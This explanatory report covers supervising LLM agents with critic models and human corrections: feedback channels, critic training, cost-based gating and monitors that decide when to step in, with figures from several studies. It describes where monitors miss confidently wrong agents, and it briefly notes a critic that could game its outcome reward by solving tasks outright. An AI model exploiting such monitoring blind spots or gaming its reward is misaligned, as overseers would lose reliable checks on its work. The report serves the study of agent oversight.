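# Overseeing LLM agents with AI critique and human corrections

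## What the two feedback channels are

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in response to the text it is given. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools, which let it do things like change a flight instead of only describing how. Tools are functions, such as a flight search or a booking update, that the model calls by writing their names and settings. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next call. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or reaches its step limit.

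An agent's early mistake tends to spoil the steps that follow, so its work is worth checking while it is in progress. A second language model, called a critic, can read what the agent has done and point out faults. A human overseer can do this too, and may be the customer the agent works for or an employee who supervises it.

### A cancelled flight

An airline has cancelled a traveller's Thursday afternoon flight from Seattle to Boston. She asks an agent to get her to Boston by noon on Friday and to spend no more than $400. The agent has roughly the tools that *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists for a simulated airline agent: it can read a reservation, search for direct and one-stop flights, change the flights on a reservation, and transfer the customer to a human colleague. It searches and finds three options:

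- a direct flight on Thursday at 3 pm, for $460
- a direct flight on Thursday at 11 pm, landing early on Friday, for $340
- a one-stop flight on Thursday at 11 am, for $385

The agent prepares to book the 3 pm flight because it is closest to the one she lost. That flight breaks her limit, which a critic can tell from her request and the search results. Suppose the critic objects and the agent switches to the 11 pm flight. That flight meets every condition she wrote down, but the agent should book the 11 am one instead, because she dislikes night flights and didn't think to mention it.

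The second error is ordinary. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing web tasks with an agent. Participants said they often didn't state a preference, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent act against it.

However, the operator decides what a critic can read. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, built a critic for simulated airline and retail agents and gave it information the agent lacked, including the correct actions and the customer's hidden scenario. Such a critic would easily catch the second error if the scenario mentioned night flights. But someone had to write that scenario, and real travellers don't come with one. Unless an old booking or customer profile records the preference, only the traveller can supply it.

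AI critics and people have different strengths, which is the main reason to use both. An AI critic takes some computation, but it can read every step of every run without getting tired. Liu, Bai and colleagues note in *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* that human feedback ties an agent closely to human values, but that relying on it alone is often impractical because experts would have to monitor and adjust the agent continuously. Model judges reduce that burden but have their own biases, such as favouring longer answers. People know their own preferences, at least once they see them violated, and they bear the consequences of the agent's choices, as a traveller does when an agent books an overnight flight.

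### What each kind of feedback carries

Both reviewers work from the trajectory, the full record of one run. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) divides it into steps, each containing the agent's reasoning, its action and the observation it receives. In one step of the flight example, the agent reasons that it needs flights arriving before Friday noon, calls the search tool, and receives the three flights with their prices. An action can also be a message to the customer.

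The critic and the person rarely see the same amount of this record. *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, tests agents that serve customers played by a language model. The customer reads the agent's messages but not its tool calls. A traveller in that position might read "I can offer you a flight for $340" and never learn that the 11 am flight exists. The critic sees that flight in the search results but has no reason to prefer it.

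A critique is the critic's written verdict, with an explanation of the fault and sometimes a proposed fix. In the flight example, the critic might write, "This booking is wrong. The fare is $460 and the limit is $400. Take the $340 flight instead." The verdict and explanation are right, but the fix is a bad one because it puts the traveller on a night flight. It therefore helps to keep the parts separate, as Zeng and colleagues do, using "critique" only for the explanation. The agent can use a corrected action at this step. An explanation of what was wrong with its own choice should also help when the next search returns a flight at $420.

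How does a critique change anything? Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, describe the usual mechanism. The critic reads the run so far and writes an analysis with advice for the next steps. Software then attaches this text to the agent's context, meaning everything the agent's model reads before it produces its next action. In their notation

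s̃ₜ = sₜ ⊕ cₜ

where sₜ is the record of the run up to step t, cₜ is the critique, and ⊕ simply means that one follows the other. The agent chooses its next action from s̃ₜ instead of sₜ. Nothing in this arrangement forces it to obey. The critic can run on a schedule or at random, or the agent can have a tool for requesting a critique when it wants one.

A correction is a human change to what the agent does. The traveller might edit the agent's plan, replace its chosen flight with another, state a preference, or take over and make the booking herself. A correction can be as small as "No night flights, please", which takes her seconds and supplies the one fact that rereading the trajectory could not reveal.

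Corrections differ a lot in how much they explain. If the traveller takes over and clicks on the 11 am flight, the agent learns which flight she wanted but has to guess why. It could conclude that she likes early departures, or even layovers. In their survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off between how informative feedback is and how much effort it takes. Ratings are easy to collect but give the agent little to improve on, while direct edits are far more informative but take more effort. Signals that the system infers from behaviour require no extra effort from the person but are ambiguous.

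An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action. For example, the airline rules in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, require the agent to list the details of any booking change and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it. The answer gives the agent very little information. If the traveller says "no" to an 11 pm flight, the agent learns that something is wrong with it but not what, and could reasonably propose one at 11:40 pm. A "yes" is not much clearer, since the traveller may have checked the price but not the departure time. People also stop reading prompts carefully when they get too many.

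Unlike a critique, an approval prompt makes the action wait for an answer. A well-made question can also draw out more than a yes or no. In one τ-bench conversation, a simulated customer wants a full-size keyboard with clicky switches and a coloured backlight, but the shop has none in stock. The agent offers two keyboards that each lack part of this, and the customer replies that the switches matter more than the backlight. That reply is a correction as this report uses the term, because it states a preference and changes what the agent does next.

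### Whose word reaches the agent

With a critic and a person both available, somebody has to decide how their judgements get to the agent.

In parallel channels, the critic and the person judge independently, and each can change what the agent does. The critic's objection to the $460 fare goes straight into the agent's context. The traveller watches the proposed bookings and types that she won't fly overnight. Together they can catch both errors, but they can also contradict each other, as when the critic recommends the $340 flight she has just ruled out. Parallel channels therefore need a rule for which one the agent should follow when they conflict.

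In serial assistance, the critic advises the person, and only the person's decision reaches the agent. For example, the critic tells the traveller that the proposed flight costs $60 more than her limit, and she decides what to do. She can overrule the critic using information it lacks, since she may prefer paying the extra $60 to changing planes. The weakness is that the agent depends on her to pass on what the critic notices. She may ignore a correct warning, which then never reaches the agent, or believe a wrong one and pass the mistake on as her instruction. Accepting wrong advice that one would have done better without is called over-reliance.

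Routing sends each case to either the AI reviewer or a person, most often according to the AI's confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call this "hybridization", a term they also use for averaging the two judgements. In their routing scheme, the AI's judgement stands where its confidence is high, and people judge the rest. They contrast hybridization with "rater assistance", their name for the serial arrangement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, draws the same distinction between showing people a model's critiques and combining separate human and AI labels.

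Both of these works are about people who rate finished AI outputs. Applying the idea to a running agent is more complicated, because an agent that passes a case to a person (an escalation) has to wait for the reply or carry on without it. The flight example shows a more basic problem. The 11 pm flight meets all the stated conditions, so the critic is rightly very confident and the case never goes to the traveller. High confidence about the written request is no evidence about the unwritten part of it, so a router that uses confidence alone will tend to miss exactly the errors that only she could catch.

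A system can route decisions by reversibility as well as by confidence. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files under human supervision. Its developers label each type of action by whether it can be undone. Uploading a file always triggers an approval prompt, and scrolling a page never does. For in-between actions such as clicking a button, which might submit a payment or just open a menu, a language model decides whether the user is asked. If the user is asked, their answer determines what the agent does.

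### When feedback can arrive

An AI critic or a person can step in at several points during an agent's run, and the same comment is more useful at some points than at others.

- **On the plan.** Magentic-UI shows the user a written plan, which the user can edit before accepting it. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an employee booking a shuttle to work who supplies the correct booking link and clarifies the pick-up spot before anything happens. The traveller could add "daytime only" at this stage for almost no effort. Whether she would is another matter, since a plan that says "find a flight under $400" gives her nothing to object to.

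- **Before an action.** *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a check that runs just before an irreversible change to a customer's records. A prompt asks the model whether the change still satisfies all the customer's requests and whether it could block a later one. The agent then keeps the action, revises it, asks the customer, or stops because the company's records contradict it. This is the last point at which both flight errors are still free to fix.

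- **During the run.** Between two steps, a critic's message can enter the agent's context, which is where Li and colleagues insert theirs. A person can pause the agent, type an instruction or take the controls for a while. The traveller needs to be watching for this to help, or the agent needs to stop and ask.

- **After the result.** The user can go back through the agent's actions and ask follow-up questions. Li and colleagues also study rolling a finished run back to an earlier step and continuing from there with new advice, before anyone accepts the result. That suits a simulation or a draft document, where the earlier state is easy to restore. A ticket that the airline has already issued may cost money to undo.

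- **Later, in training.** The critic that Zeng and colleagues built reviews each step after the agent has carried it out and never blocks or changes anything. Its output becomes material for fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the model itself. Human corrections can serve the same purpose. As Zou and colleagues point out, feedback after a task doesn't disrupt the work, but it has no effect on the task that prompted it. Our traveller still takes the night flight, and a later customer might not.

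## How a critic model advises a running agent

### One critique cycle

The designers of a critic decide what it can read, how specific its advice is and how that advice reaches the agent. These choices affect which errors the critic can catch and how much harm a wrong critique can do.

Just after its search, the flight agent is leaning towards the 3 pm flight for $460. It could now call Caddie, the critic that Polezhaev and colleagues built. The agent calls Caddie by emitting an empty tag, so it can't ask a question, and Caddie gives general feedback on the run so far. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds and moves objects by typing commands, Caddie reads the task, the past actions, the latest observation, the commands available now and its own earlier critiques. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) describes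 a system called SAG whose critic also reads the agent's reasoning for the current step. That critic might detect that the agent misread the fare limit, as well as that the flight costs too much.

Neither critic can gather new information to check the agent's work. Caddie's instructions rule out tool calls, and SAG's critic has no access to correct actions or to the simulator's reward. The critics can compare a fare with the limit, but only the agent can run another search to find out whether the 11 pm flight still has seats. Checking is easier in programming. OpenAI's *Build iterative repair loops with Codex* describes a loop in which Codex, the company's coding agent, reviews code examples in documentation, repairs the broken ones, runs a validation step and repeats the process if problems remain.

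Caddie gives general advice because its instructions forbid commands and complete action sequences. For the flight, it might write that the 3 pm fare is over the limit and that the agent should compare every fare with the limit before proposing one. SAG's critic is more specific. It returns "continue" if the agent's choice looks sound, and otherwise names an action with a brief reason. Here it might name the 11 pm flight, which is wrong for this traveller. Caddie's more general advice would at least leave the agent free to offer her both flights under $400.

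The two systems also deliver the critique differently. Caddie's text reaches the agent as a user message headed "Critic feedback" and stays in the context for the rest of the run. The agent can disregard a suggestion it thinks is bad. In SAG, the software carries out the critic's suggested action directly, without giving the agent a chance to reject it. It falls back on the agent's own first choice only when the suggestion doesn't match any available action.

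Polezhaev and colleagues found that agents free to ignore advice still followed most of it, exactly or in part. The most useful kind of advice depended on the agent. On DeepDive, a set of questions that require web searches, the small model Qwen3-4B tended to stop before it had enough evidence, and gained most from advice on what to search for next. The larger Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had the answer, and gained most from advice to stop and answer. Because the agents decided when to ask for help, these comparisons are only suggestive and don't show that the advice caused the gains.

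### Three ways to build a critic

One way to train a critic is to have it imitate a better one. *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method called Critique-Guided Improvement. At each step, the agent proposes several candidate actions (five in most of the tests), the critic comments on all of them, and the agent then writes its final action.

To produce training examples, Yang and colleagues gave an expert model such as GPT-4 a reference trajectory and asked it to compare the agent's candidate actions with the best action at that step. Each critique covers whether the candidate contributes to the task, whether the environment allows it, and whether it wastes steps. It ends with a grade from "Excellent" to "Very Poor" and a suggested revision. They kept only critiques from runs that succeeded, then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write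 similar critiques without seeing the reference trajectory.

The tests covered a simulated web shop, a set of school science tasks and a crafting game based on Minecraft. Without critique, an agent built on the same Llama model as the critic averaged 12.65 points out of 100. It averaged 32.28 with GPT-4o as its critic and 61.44 with the trained critic. When the untrained Llama model critiqued its own actions, the average fell to 10.19. The small trained critic probably beat GPT-4o because it had learned from critiques whose author knew a good solution.

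The trained critic produced its largest gain, from 14.48 to 68.51, on the science benchmark ScienceWorld. Yang and colleagues describe 350 of their training simulations as coming from that benchmark's test set. If that description is accurate, some of the gain may come from familiarity with the tasks.

The critic helped much less when the Llama agent had already been fine-tuned on expert trajectories. That agent averaged 51.66 alone and 62.21 with the critic, and it did slightly worse with the critic on the web shop. Yang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had made the agent less able to use critique, so they also trained the agent on successful runs and on examples of critiques followed by good revisions. After three rounds, it averaged 74.20, compared with 58.21 for an agent trained on its own successful runs without critiques.

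Polezhaev and colleagues train Caddie without any example critiques. Their training signal is whether the agent succeeds after reading what the critic wrote, and it works like this:

1. The agent starts a task, and the software stops it at a randomly chosen step.
2. The critic writes 16 different critiques of the run up to that point.
3. For each critique, the agent continues from the same state to the end of the task. A success earns that critique a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0.
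4. Training makes the critic more likely to write critiques like those that beat the group's average, and less likely to write the others. The agent's own model stays frozen, meaning that its parameters don't change.

The size of each adjustment depends on

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is the reward of critique i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 continuations succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each successful critique gets about +1.7 and each unsuccessful one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the group shows nothing about which critique was better, and the software discards it.

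A single continuation is a noisy test of a critique, since an agent can fail despite good advice or succeed despite bad advice. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried averaging over five continuations per critique, but the final results were similar, so they kept using one continuation, which takes less compute.

The third way to build a critic is to prompt an off-the-shelf model, which requires no training signal. The table compares prompted critics with Caddie. MuSiQue is a set of questions that require an agent to combine facts from several passages. τ³ is a later version of the simulated customer-service tests from the previous section. Caddie trained on ALFWorld for the ALFWorld row and on MuSiQue for all the others, with Qwen3-4B as the agent in both cases.

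| Task and agent | No critic | Prompted Qwen3-4B | Prompted Kimi K3 | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| MuSiQue, Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B | 23.8% | 20.2% | 30.2% | 49.7% |
| τ³ retail, Qwen3.8-27B | 50.3% | 53.8% | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| τ³ airline, Qwen3.8-27B | 74.4% | 74.4% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Caddie starts from the same model as the prompted Qwen3-4B critic, so the gap between their columns is the effect of training. This gap is large on the tasks Caddie trained for. The second row is more surprising because a 4-billion-parameter critic improved Kimi K3, a much stronger agent that it had never advised in training.

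The effects of prompted critics are harder to predict. Kimi K3 was the best critic in the table for retail customers, but it lowered the same agent's score by 12 points with airline customers. Kimi K3 also succeeded less often on MuSiQue when it acted as its own critic. The next section discusses why critique can hurt.

The airline figures come from 20 tasks with eight runs each, so Caddie's gain there is 6 extra successes in 160 runs. Caddie's gains also depended on its training data. The customer-service rows use a version trained on Wikipedia searches. A version trained on searches of passages supplied with each question lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success on DeepDive from 48.8% to 44.5%.

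Polezhaev and colleagues also tried training the agent instead of a critic on MuSiQue. This raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 21.6% to 49.7%, slightly more than Caddie had achieved with the untrained agent. When they then froze the improved agent and trained a new critic for it, the success rate rose to 63.6%. A critic can therefore improve results even after the agent's own training has levelled off, and it is also an option for people who can't retrain the agent they use.

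Outcome-based training needs an environment that the software can restore to the same state and replay many times, which is feasible in a simulated household but much harder with a live booking system. Another problem arises when an agent could solve the task in one pass, as with a self-contained maths problem. The critic can then earn its reward by working out the whole solution for the agent to copy, which teaches it to solve problems rather than give advice.

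### When to call the critic

The simplest schedule is to call the critic at every step, as Yang and colleagues do. Nothing goes unreviewed, but the critic has to read a growing trajectory again and again, and its comments make the agent's context longer too. Park and colleagues ran LAC, an earlier method of this type, on ALFWorld. It used 339,000 tokens per task, against 55,000 for the same agent without a critic. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually charge by them.)

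Calling the critic once at a fixed step takes little compute, but the choice of step matters a lot. When Polezhaev and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B one critique per MuSiQue question, it succeeded on 17.8% of questions with the critique at step 3 and 30.9% at step 4. Some differences like this are easy to explain. In the airline tasks, a critique at step 2 can stop the agent from pursuing the wrong database record, but by step 3 the agent may already have committed to it. Other jumps were harder to explain, and the best step differed between agents.

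Letting the agent ask for help removes the need to pick a step for the critique. The results in the table above come from this arrangement, with at most three critiques per run. Agents that asked usually did so once. The choice wasn't entirely theirs, because the ALFWorld prompt describes reviews as a normal part of the work and tells the agent to use at least one. Polezhaev and colleagues also list several cases where a critique at a fixed step led to better results. In one, Qwen3.8-27B answered 25.9% of questions correctly with a critique at step 4 and 19.1% when it chose the step itself.

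### A gate that weighs cost against benefit

Instead of relying on the agent to ask, SAG uses a gate, a small calculation before each action that decides whether to call the critic. Park and colleagues start from the principle that a critique is worth having when the improvement it is likely to bring exceeds its cost. They approximate the expected improvement as ρ · γ · P(error), where P(error) is the probability that the agent's next action is wrong, ρ is the probability that the critic fixes a wrong action, and γ is how much a fix improves the outcome. With c as the cost of a call, the critic is worth calling when

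P(error) > c / (ρ · γ)

Suppose the critic fixes half of all wrong actions, each fix raises the chance of finishing the task by 20 percentage points, and a call is worth making if it raises that chance by more than one point on average. Calling the critic is then worthwhile whenever the agent has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

The formula leaves out the chance that the critic replaces a correct action with a wrong one. Including it would raise the threshold for calling the critic, especially at steps where the agent is probably right. It would also help explain how critique at every step can do worse than critique at only a few steps.

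Nobody can observe P(error) directly during a run, so the gate uses the agent's uncertainty in its place. For each available action, the software computes how probable the agent's model finds the text of that action, then rescales these values so that they add up to 1. Call the result q(a), and let a₁ and a₂ be the two most probable of n available actions. The gate computes

H = −(1 / log n) · Σ q(a) log q(a)

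m = log q(a₁) − log q(a₂)

S = H + 1[m < δ]

and calls the critic if S > τ.

H is the normalised entropy, which is 0 when one action has all the probability and 1 when all actions are equally likely. The margin m is small when the top two actions are nearly tied. The term 1[m < δ] equals 1 when m is below δ and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues set τ to 0.4 and δ to 0.2 in their main experiments. At these settings, a near-tie always triggers a call because it adds 1 to S. The rule therefore simplifies to calling the critic when H is above 0.4 or the top action is less than about 1.22 times as likely as the runner-up.

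Suppose the flight agent gives its three options probabilities of 46%, 42% and 12%. The top two are nearly tied, so the gate calls the critic. With probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, H is about 0.36 and the agent acts without calling the critic. With 80%, 10% and 10%, H is about 0.58, which is high enough to call the critic even though one option is much more likely than the others.

All of this assumes the agent tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. An agent that is confidently wrong, as it could be about the night flight, will not trigger the gate. The gate also needs a finite list of actions to compare. In the simulated web shop, Park and colleagues apply it to the links and buttons on a page but not to search queries, which could be any text. A coding agent that writes its own commands would need a different measure of uncertainty.

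SAG uses the same model for the critic and the agent, with different prompts, so a stronger adviser can't explain its results. Fine-tuning could, because after every ten successful tasks SAG fine-tunes the agent on the actions from its successful runs, including those the critic supplied. Park and colleagues therefore ran versions with identical fine-tuning but no critique, or with critique at every step. In this table, the agent is Qwen2.5-7B, token counts are per task, and BabyAI-Text is a small grid world where agents follow written instructions.

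| Critique | ALFWorld | BabyAI-Text | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2%, 57,000 tokens | 40.8%, 56,000 tokens | 15.3%, 12,000 tokens |
| Every step (LAC) | 74.2%, 341,000 tokens | 67.2%, 438,000 tokens | 32.1%, 84,000 tokens |
| Gated (SAG) | 78.3%, 56,000 tokens | 70.0%, 78,000 tokens | 37.0%, 9,000 tokens |

SAG's clearest advantage over constant critique is that it uses fewer tokens. On ALFWorld, it called its critic 2.6 times per task on average and used about a sixth as many tokens. Its higher success rate is much less certain, because the 4-point difference on ALFWorld is five or six tasks out of 134, and Park and colleagues report success rates of 62.0% and 74.8% for two other versions of constant critique on the same benchmark. Gated critique seems to succeed about as often as constant critique, and perhaps somewhat more often, while using far fewer tokens.

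The threshold τ controls the trade-off between token use and success. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 cut token use on ALFWorld from 74,000 to 56,000 and lowered success by less than a percentage point. At 0.7, the agent missed too much useful advice and success fell to 66.1%. The agent also needed less critique as it learned. Over the ALFWorld tasks, calls to the critic fell from 2.85 to 1.10 per task while success rose from 71% to 83%.

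Stronger agents gain less from SAG. On ALFWorld, it raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's score from 25.4% to 78.3%, but a 32-billion-parameter agent's only from 79.1% to 87.2%. Both are Qwen2.5 models from 2024, and current agents are far more capable, so the large gains for small models are probably weak evidence of how much a gate would help a frontier agent. The token savings may carry over better, because constant critique uses many tokens however good the agent is.

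### Critics in coding products

Two available coding agents, Google's Jules and the open-source OpenHands, have built-in critics. These critics normally review work at natural stopping points rather than before every action.

*Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes the first version of the Jules critic. After Jules writes a patch (a set of proposed code changes), the critic reads the patch and its description in a single pass. It flags problems but doesn't fix them. For example, it might flag a patch that passes all the tests but contains a logic error that would show up on other inputs. Jules then revises the patch, and the critic can review it again until it finds nothing more to flag. The user sees the code only after this review is finished.

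That first version couldn't use tools such as a code interpreter, though Google planned to add them. Korevec and colleagues say their goals are fewer poor-quality submissions, better test coverage and stronger security. They publish no measurements of these and still tell users to review the code carefully.

OpenHands' *Critic* describes a critic that runs by default when the agent sends a message or finishes a task, since running it after every action would slow the conversation down. The critic returns a predicted probability of success, along with probabilities for specific problems such as insufficient testing. Users can just read these scores or turn on iterative refinement, which sends the work back to the agent.

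According to its guide, the OpenHands command-line tool sends work back to the agent if the predicted success is below 60% or if any single problem has a probability above 75%. The agent receives a message that the task appears incomplete, with the score, any detected problems and a request to check each requirement. By default, this can happen up to three times. The message might list "Insufficient Testing (82%)" but not which test is missing. Unlike Caddie's critiques, it includes almost no explanation, so the agent has to find the fault itself.

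In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained this critic partly on whether users kept the agent's code, a method described in the section on training. The critic's predictions of that outcome are useful but far from reliable. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, given one piece of work whose code was kept and one whose code wasn't, the critic scores the kept one higher about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

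The same post reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automated tests. On problems where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, picking one of eight attempts at random solved 57.9%, while picking the one the critic scored highest solved 73.8%. Accepting the first attempt whose score passed a set threshold did about as well and needed only 1.35 attempts on average.

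Both results involve choosing among finished attempts, where the critic only has to rank good work above bad. Iterative refinement also requires the agent to find and fix the problem after reading a score and a few labels. OpenHands offers iterative refinement as an experimental feature, but the post gives no success rate for it.

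## When an agent follows bad critique

Suppose the flight agent has correctly chosen the 11 am flight for $385. Before it books, the critic points out that the 11 pm flight is direct and costs $45 less, so the agent switches to the wrong flight. A critic improves results only if it fixes more runs than it ruins in this way.

### The break-even point

Let p be the probability that the agent succeeds on its own. Let r be the probability that critique repairs a run that would have failed, and h the probability that it breaks a run that would have succeeded. Critique then changes the success rate by

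(1 − p)r − ph

This is positive only when h < r(1 − p)/p, or equivalently when p < r/(r + h).

Suppose critique repairs 30% of failing runs. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed more often with critique as long as it breaks fewer than 30% of successful runs. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the limit is 3.3%. A better agent needs a more careful critic because it has fewer failures to repair and more successes to lose.

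*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition in terms of the failure rate and tests it with a small critic that predicts whether a run will fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen failing case as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. When the predicted risk passed 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure.

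The table gives success rates for each agent alone and the range across four versions of the intervention. HotPotQA questions require facts from several articles, and GAIA tests general assistants on tasks such as web research.

| Agent | HotPotQA: alone, with critic | GAIA: alone, with critic | ALFWorld: alone, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0%, 49.7–54.7% | 18.9%, 8.9–14.5% | 5.8%, 6.9–8.6% |
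| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%, 66.7–70.3% | 34.4%, 23.3–31.1% | 14.7%, 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%, 34.7–38.5% | 46.7%, 12.2–16.7% | 16.1%, 15.3–16.6% |

The critic never raised an agent's average on HotPotQA or GAIA, and it sharply lowered MiniMax's. In one pass through 100 HotPotQA questions, it rescued 7 of the 42 that Qwen would have got wrong (r of about 17%) and spoiled 11 of the 58 that Qwen would have got right (h of about 19%). At those rates, the critic could only have helped an agent with a success rate below 47%.

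Almost all the damage came when the critic interrupted in the first two steps, on questions the agent would otherwise have answered immediately. For example, one question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. Qwen had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic objected and Qwen started searching. The critic then objected to the search, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax left 3% of HotPotQA questions unanswered on its own and 46% with the critic.

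Better predictions wouldn't have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that if the software had stepped in only on runs that were going to fail, the gain on HotPotQA would have been just 4 to 8 points. Choosing the better of two finished attempts, also with perfect judgement, would have gained 7 to 11 points.

The feedback was probably part of the problem, since a bare warning gives an agent little information to act on. But replacing the warning with a short explanation written by the agent's own model didn't reliably help. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score when working alone, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

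Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic before deploying it, to estimate p, r and h. In their pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen succeeded 10.7% of the time, with r at about 12% and h at about 56%. The formula gives a gain of 4.7 points, because an agent that rarely succeeds has few successes to lose. On all 202 tasks, the gains were 1.1 to 2.8 points. The pilot correctly predicted a gain, but its estimate of h was rough because it came from very few successful runs.

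### Testing advice at every step

To measure r and h properly, one has to know how the same run would have ended with and without advice. Li and colleagues did this on a large scale. They recorded runs by two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on three benchmarks: ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps and automated tests check the result. For each run, the software replayed the first t steps, inserted a message and let the agent continue to the end. It repeated this for every step except the last, with each of four kinds of message:

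- **Reflection.** The agent's own model compares the current state with the goal, and the message tells the agent to do the same before every later action.
- **Critic feedback.** A critic inspects the work in a copy of the environment without changing anything. It sends a critique and a corrected next action, or nothing if it finds no fault.
- **Stronger-model assistance.** A stronger outside model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes the next action, and the agent carries it out as given.
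- **Memory-based guidance.** An adviser reads the run alongside a note of mistakes the agent made on other tasks. It sends a diagnosis and suggested actions, together with the note.

Li and colleagues call any such intervention "steering" and record the change in the final score in a stepwise outcome table. The table covers about 82,000 continuations of 1,864 runs, including successful runs, where steering can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

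Each of the four kinds of message caused some successful AppWorld runs to fail when it was used to steer them at a random step. The most harmful kind caused about 14% of Gemma's successful runs and 32% of Qwen's to fail.

As an illustration, these losses can stand in for h in the break-even formula. Gemma completes 69.0% of the tasks on its own, so steering would have to repair at least 0.69 × 0.14 / 0.31, or 31%, of its failing runs to break even. For Qwen, which completes 65.5%, the figure is 61%. A well-designed critic wouldn't comment at random steps, so these figures are not estimates for one. Some of the loss may also come from rerunning the task, since results can change even when the software inserts no message.

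Choosing a better step didn't make it safe to advise the agent on every run. When Li and colleagues steered every AppWorld run once, at a step chosen using training data, Gemma improved but Qwen's score fell by 9.9 points.

### Detecting failure and finding the useful step

A monitor that distinguishes failing runs from successful ones must also compare steps within a run to decide when to give advice. Suppose a confusing request makes the flight agent uncertain throughout. Its high average uncertainty is a fair sign that the run will fail, but doesn't show which step to interrupt. Advice may also come too late if the monitor waits until a mistake is obvious. A warning after the agent has bought the night flight is much less useful than a suggestion, before the search, to ask about departure times.

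Li and colleagues computed 14 measures of uncertainty from the probabilities that the agent's model gave to its own text. Combined, these measures could detect failing AppWorld runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. However, the best measures for detecting failure weren't the best for picking out helpful steps. The correlation between the measures' rankings on the two tasks was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen.

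One measure, P(True), comes from asking the model whether its own step was right. For Gemma, it was among the worst detectors of failing runs but the most consistent guide to where steering helped. It was still a weak guide, since with memory-based guidance its typical correlation with the measured benefit across the steps of a failed run was only 0.15. This is a problem for methods that call a critic whenever the agent seems uncertain, such as the gate in the previous section.

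Finding the first mistake doesn't solve the problem either. In runs that steering could rescue, the first step judged wrong in hindsight usually came in the last third of the run, but steering helped most in the middle. Steering also helped less at steps judged wrong than at steps judged right. This may be because the agent has often committed to a bad approach before it does anything visibly wrong.

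The natural remedy is to train the monitor to predict how much advice would help, instead of whether the run will fail. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, changed only this training target in their system. On ALFWorld, the monitor's regret, meaning how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones, dropped from 0.51 to 0.09. The gains on two reasoning benchmarks were small.

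### A learned value of steering

Li and colleagues apply the same idea in a monitor called Value of Steering, or VoS. It estimates

V(t) = E[Δ(t) | u₁, …, u_T]

where Δ(t) is the change in the final score if steering happens after step t, E is the expected value, and u₁ to u_T are the uncertainty measures at each step. In the offline version, the monitor sees the whole run, so T is the last step. It then rolls the run back to the step with the highest estimated value. In the online version, T is the current step, and the monitor steers as soon as the estimate is high enough.

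"High enough" depends on a harm budget, which caps the share of successful runs that the monitor may disturb. The software takes the highest estimate from each successful training run and sets the threshold so that only the budgeted share of those runs would reach it. With a 10% budget and 200 successful training runs, 20 would reach the threshold. The software tries budgets from 5% to 30% and keeps the one with the best training score. The cap isn't guaranteed to hold on new tasks.

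A cap like this can greatly reduce h. If the monitor steers 10% of Qwen's good runs and breaks 32% of those, it breaks 3.2% of good runs overall. It would then need to repair only about 6% of failing runs to break even, instead of 61%. But a stricter threshold also leaves more failing runs without help.

VoS uses memory-based guidance, which was the most robust of the four kinds of message. It improved on the unsteered agent in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent, and offline or online use, by 7.8 points on average. Qwen on ALFWorld gained 25.9 points offline and 18.6 online, while the other ten combinations gained 4.9 on average. On AppWorld, where constant steering had hurt Qwen, VoS raised its score by only about one point.

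Part of the gain from critique comes from giving the agent another try. On ALFWorld, Gemma gained 10.7 points offline, but only 5.0 after Li and colleagues subtracted the effect of restarting from the same step with no message. Qwen's small online gain on AppWorld disappeared after the same subtraction.

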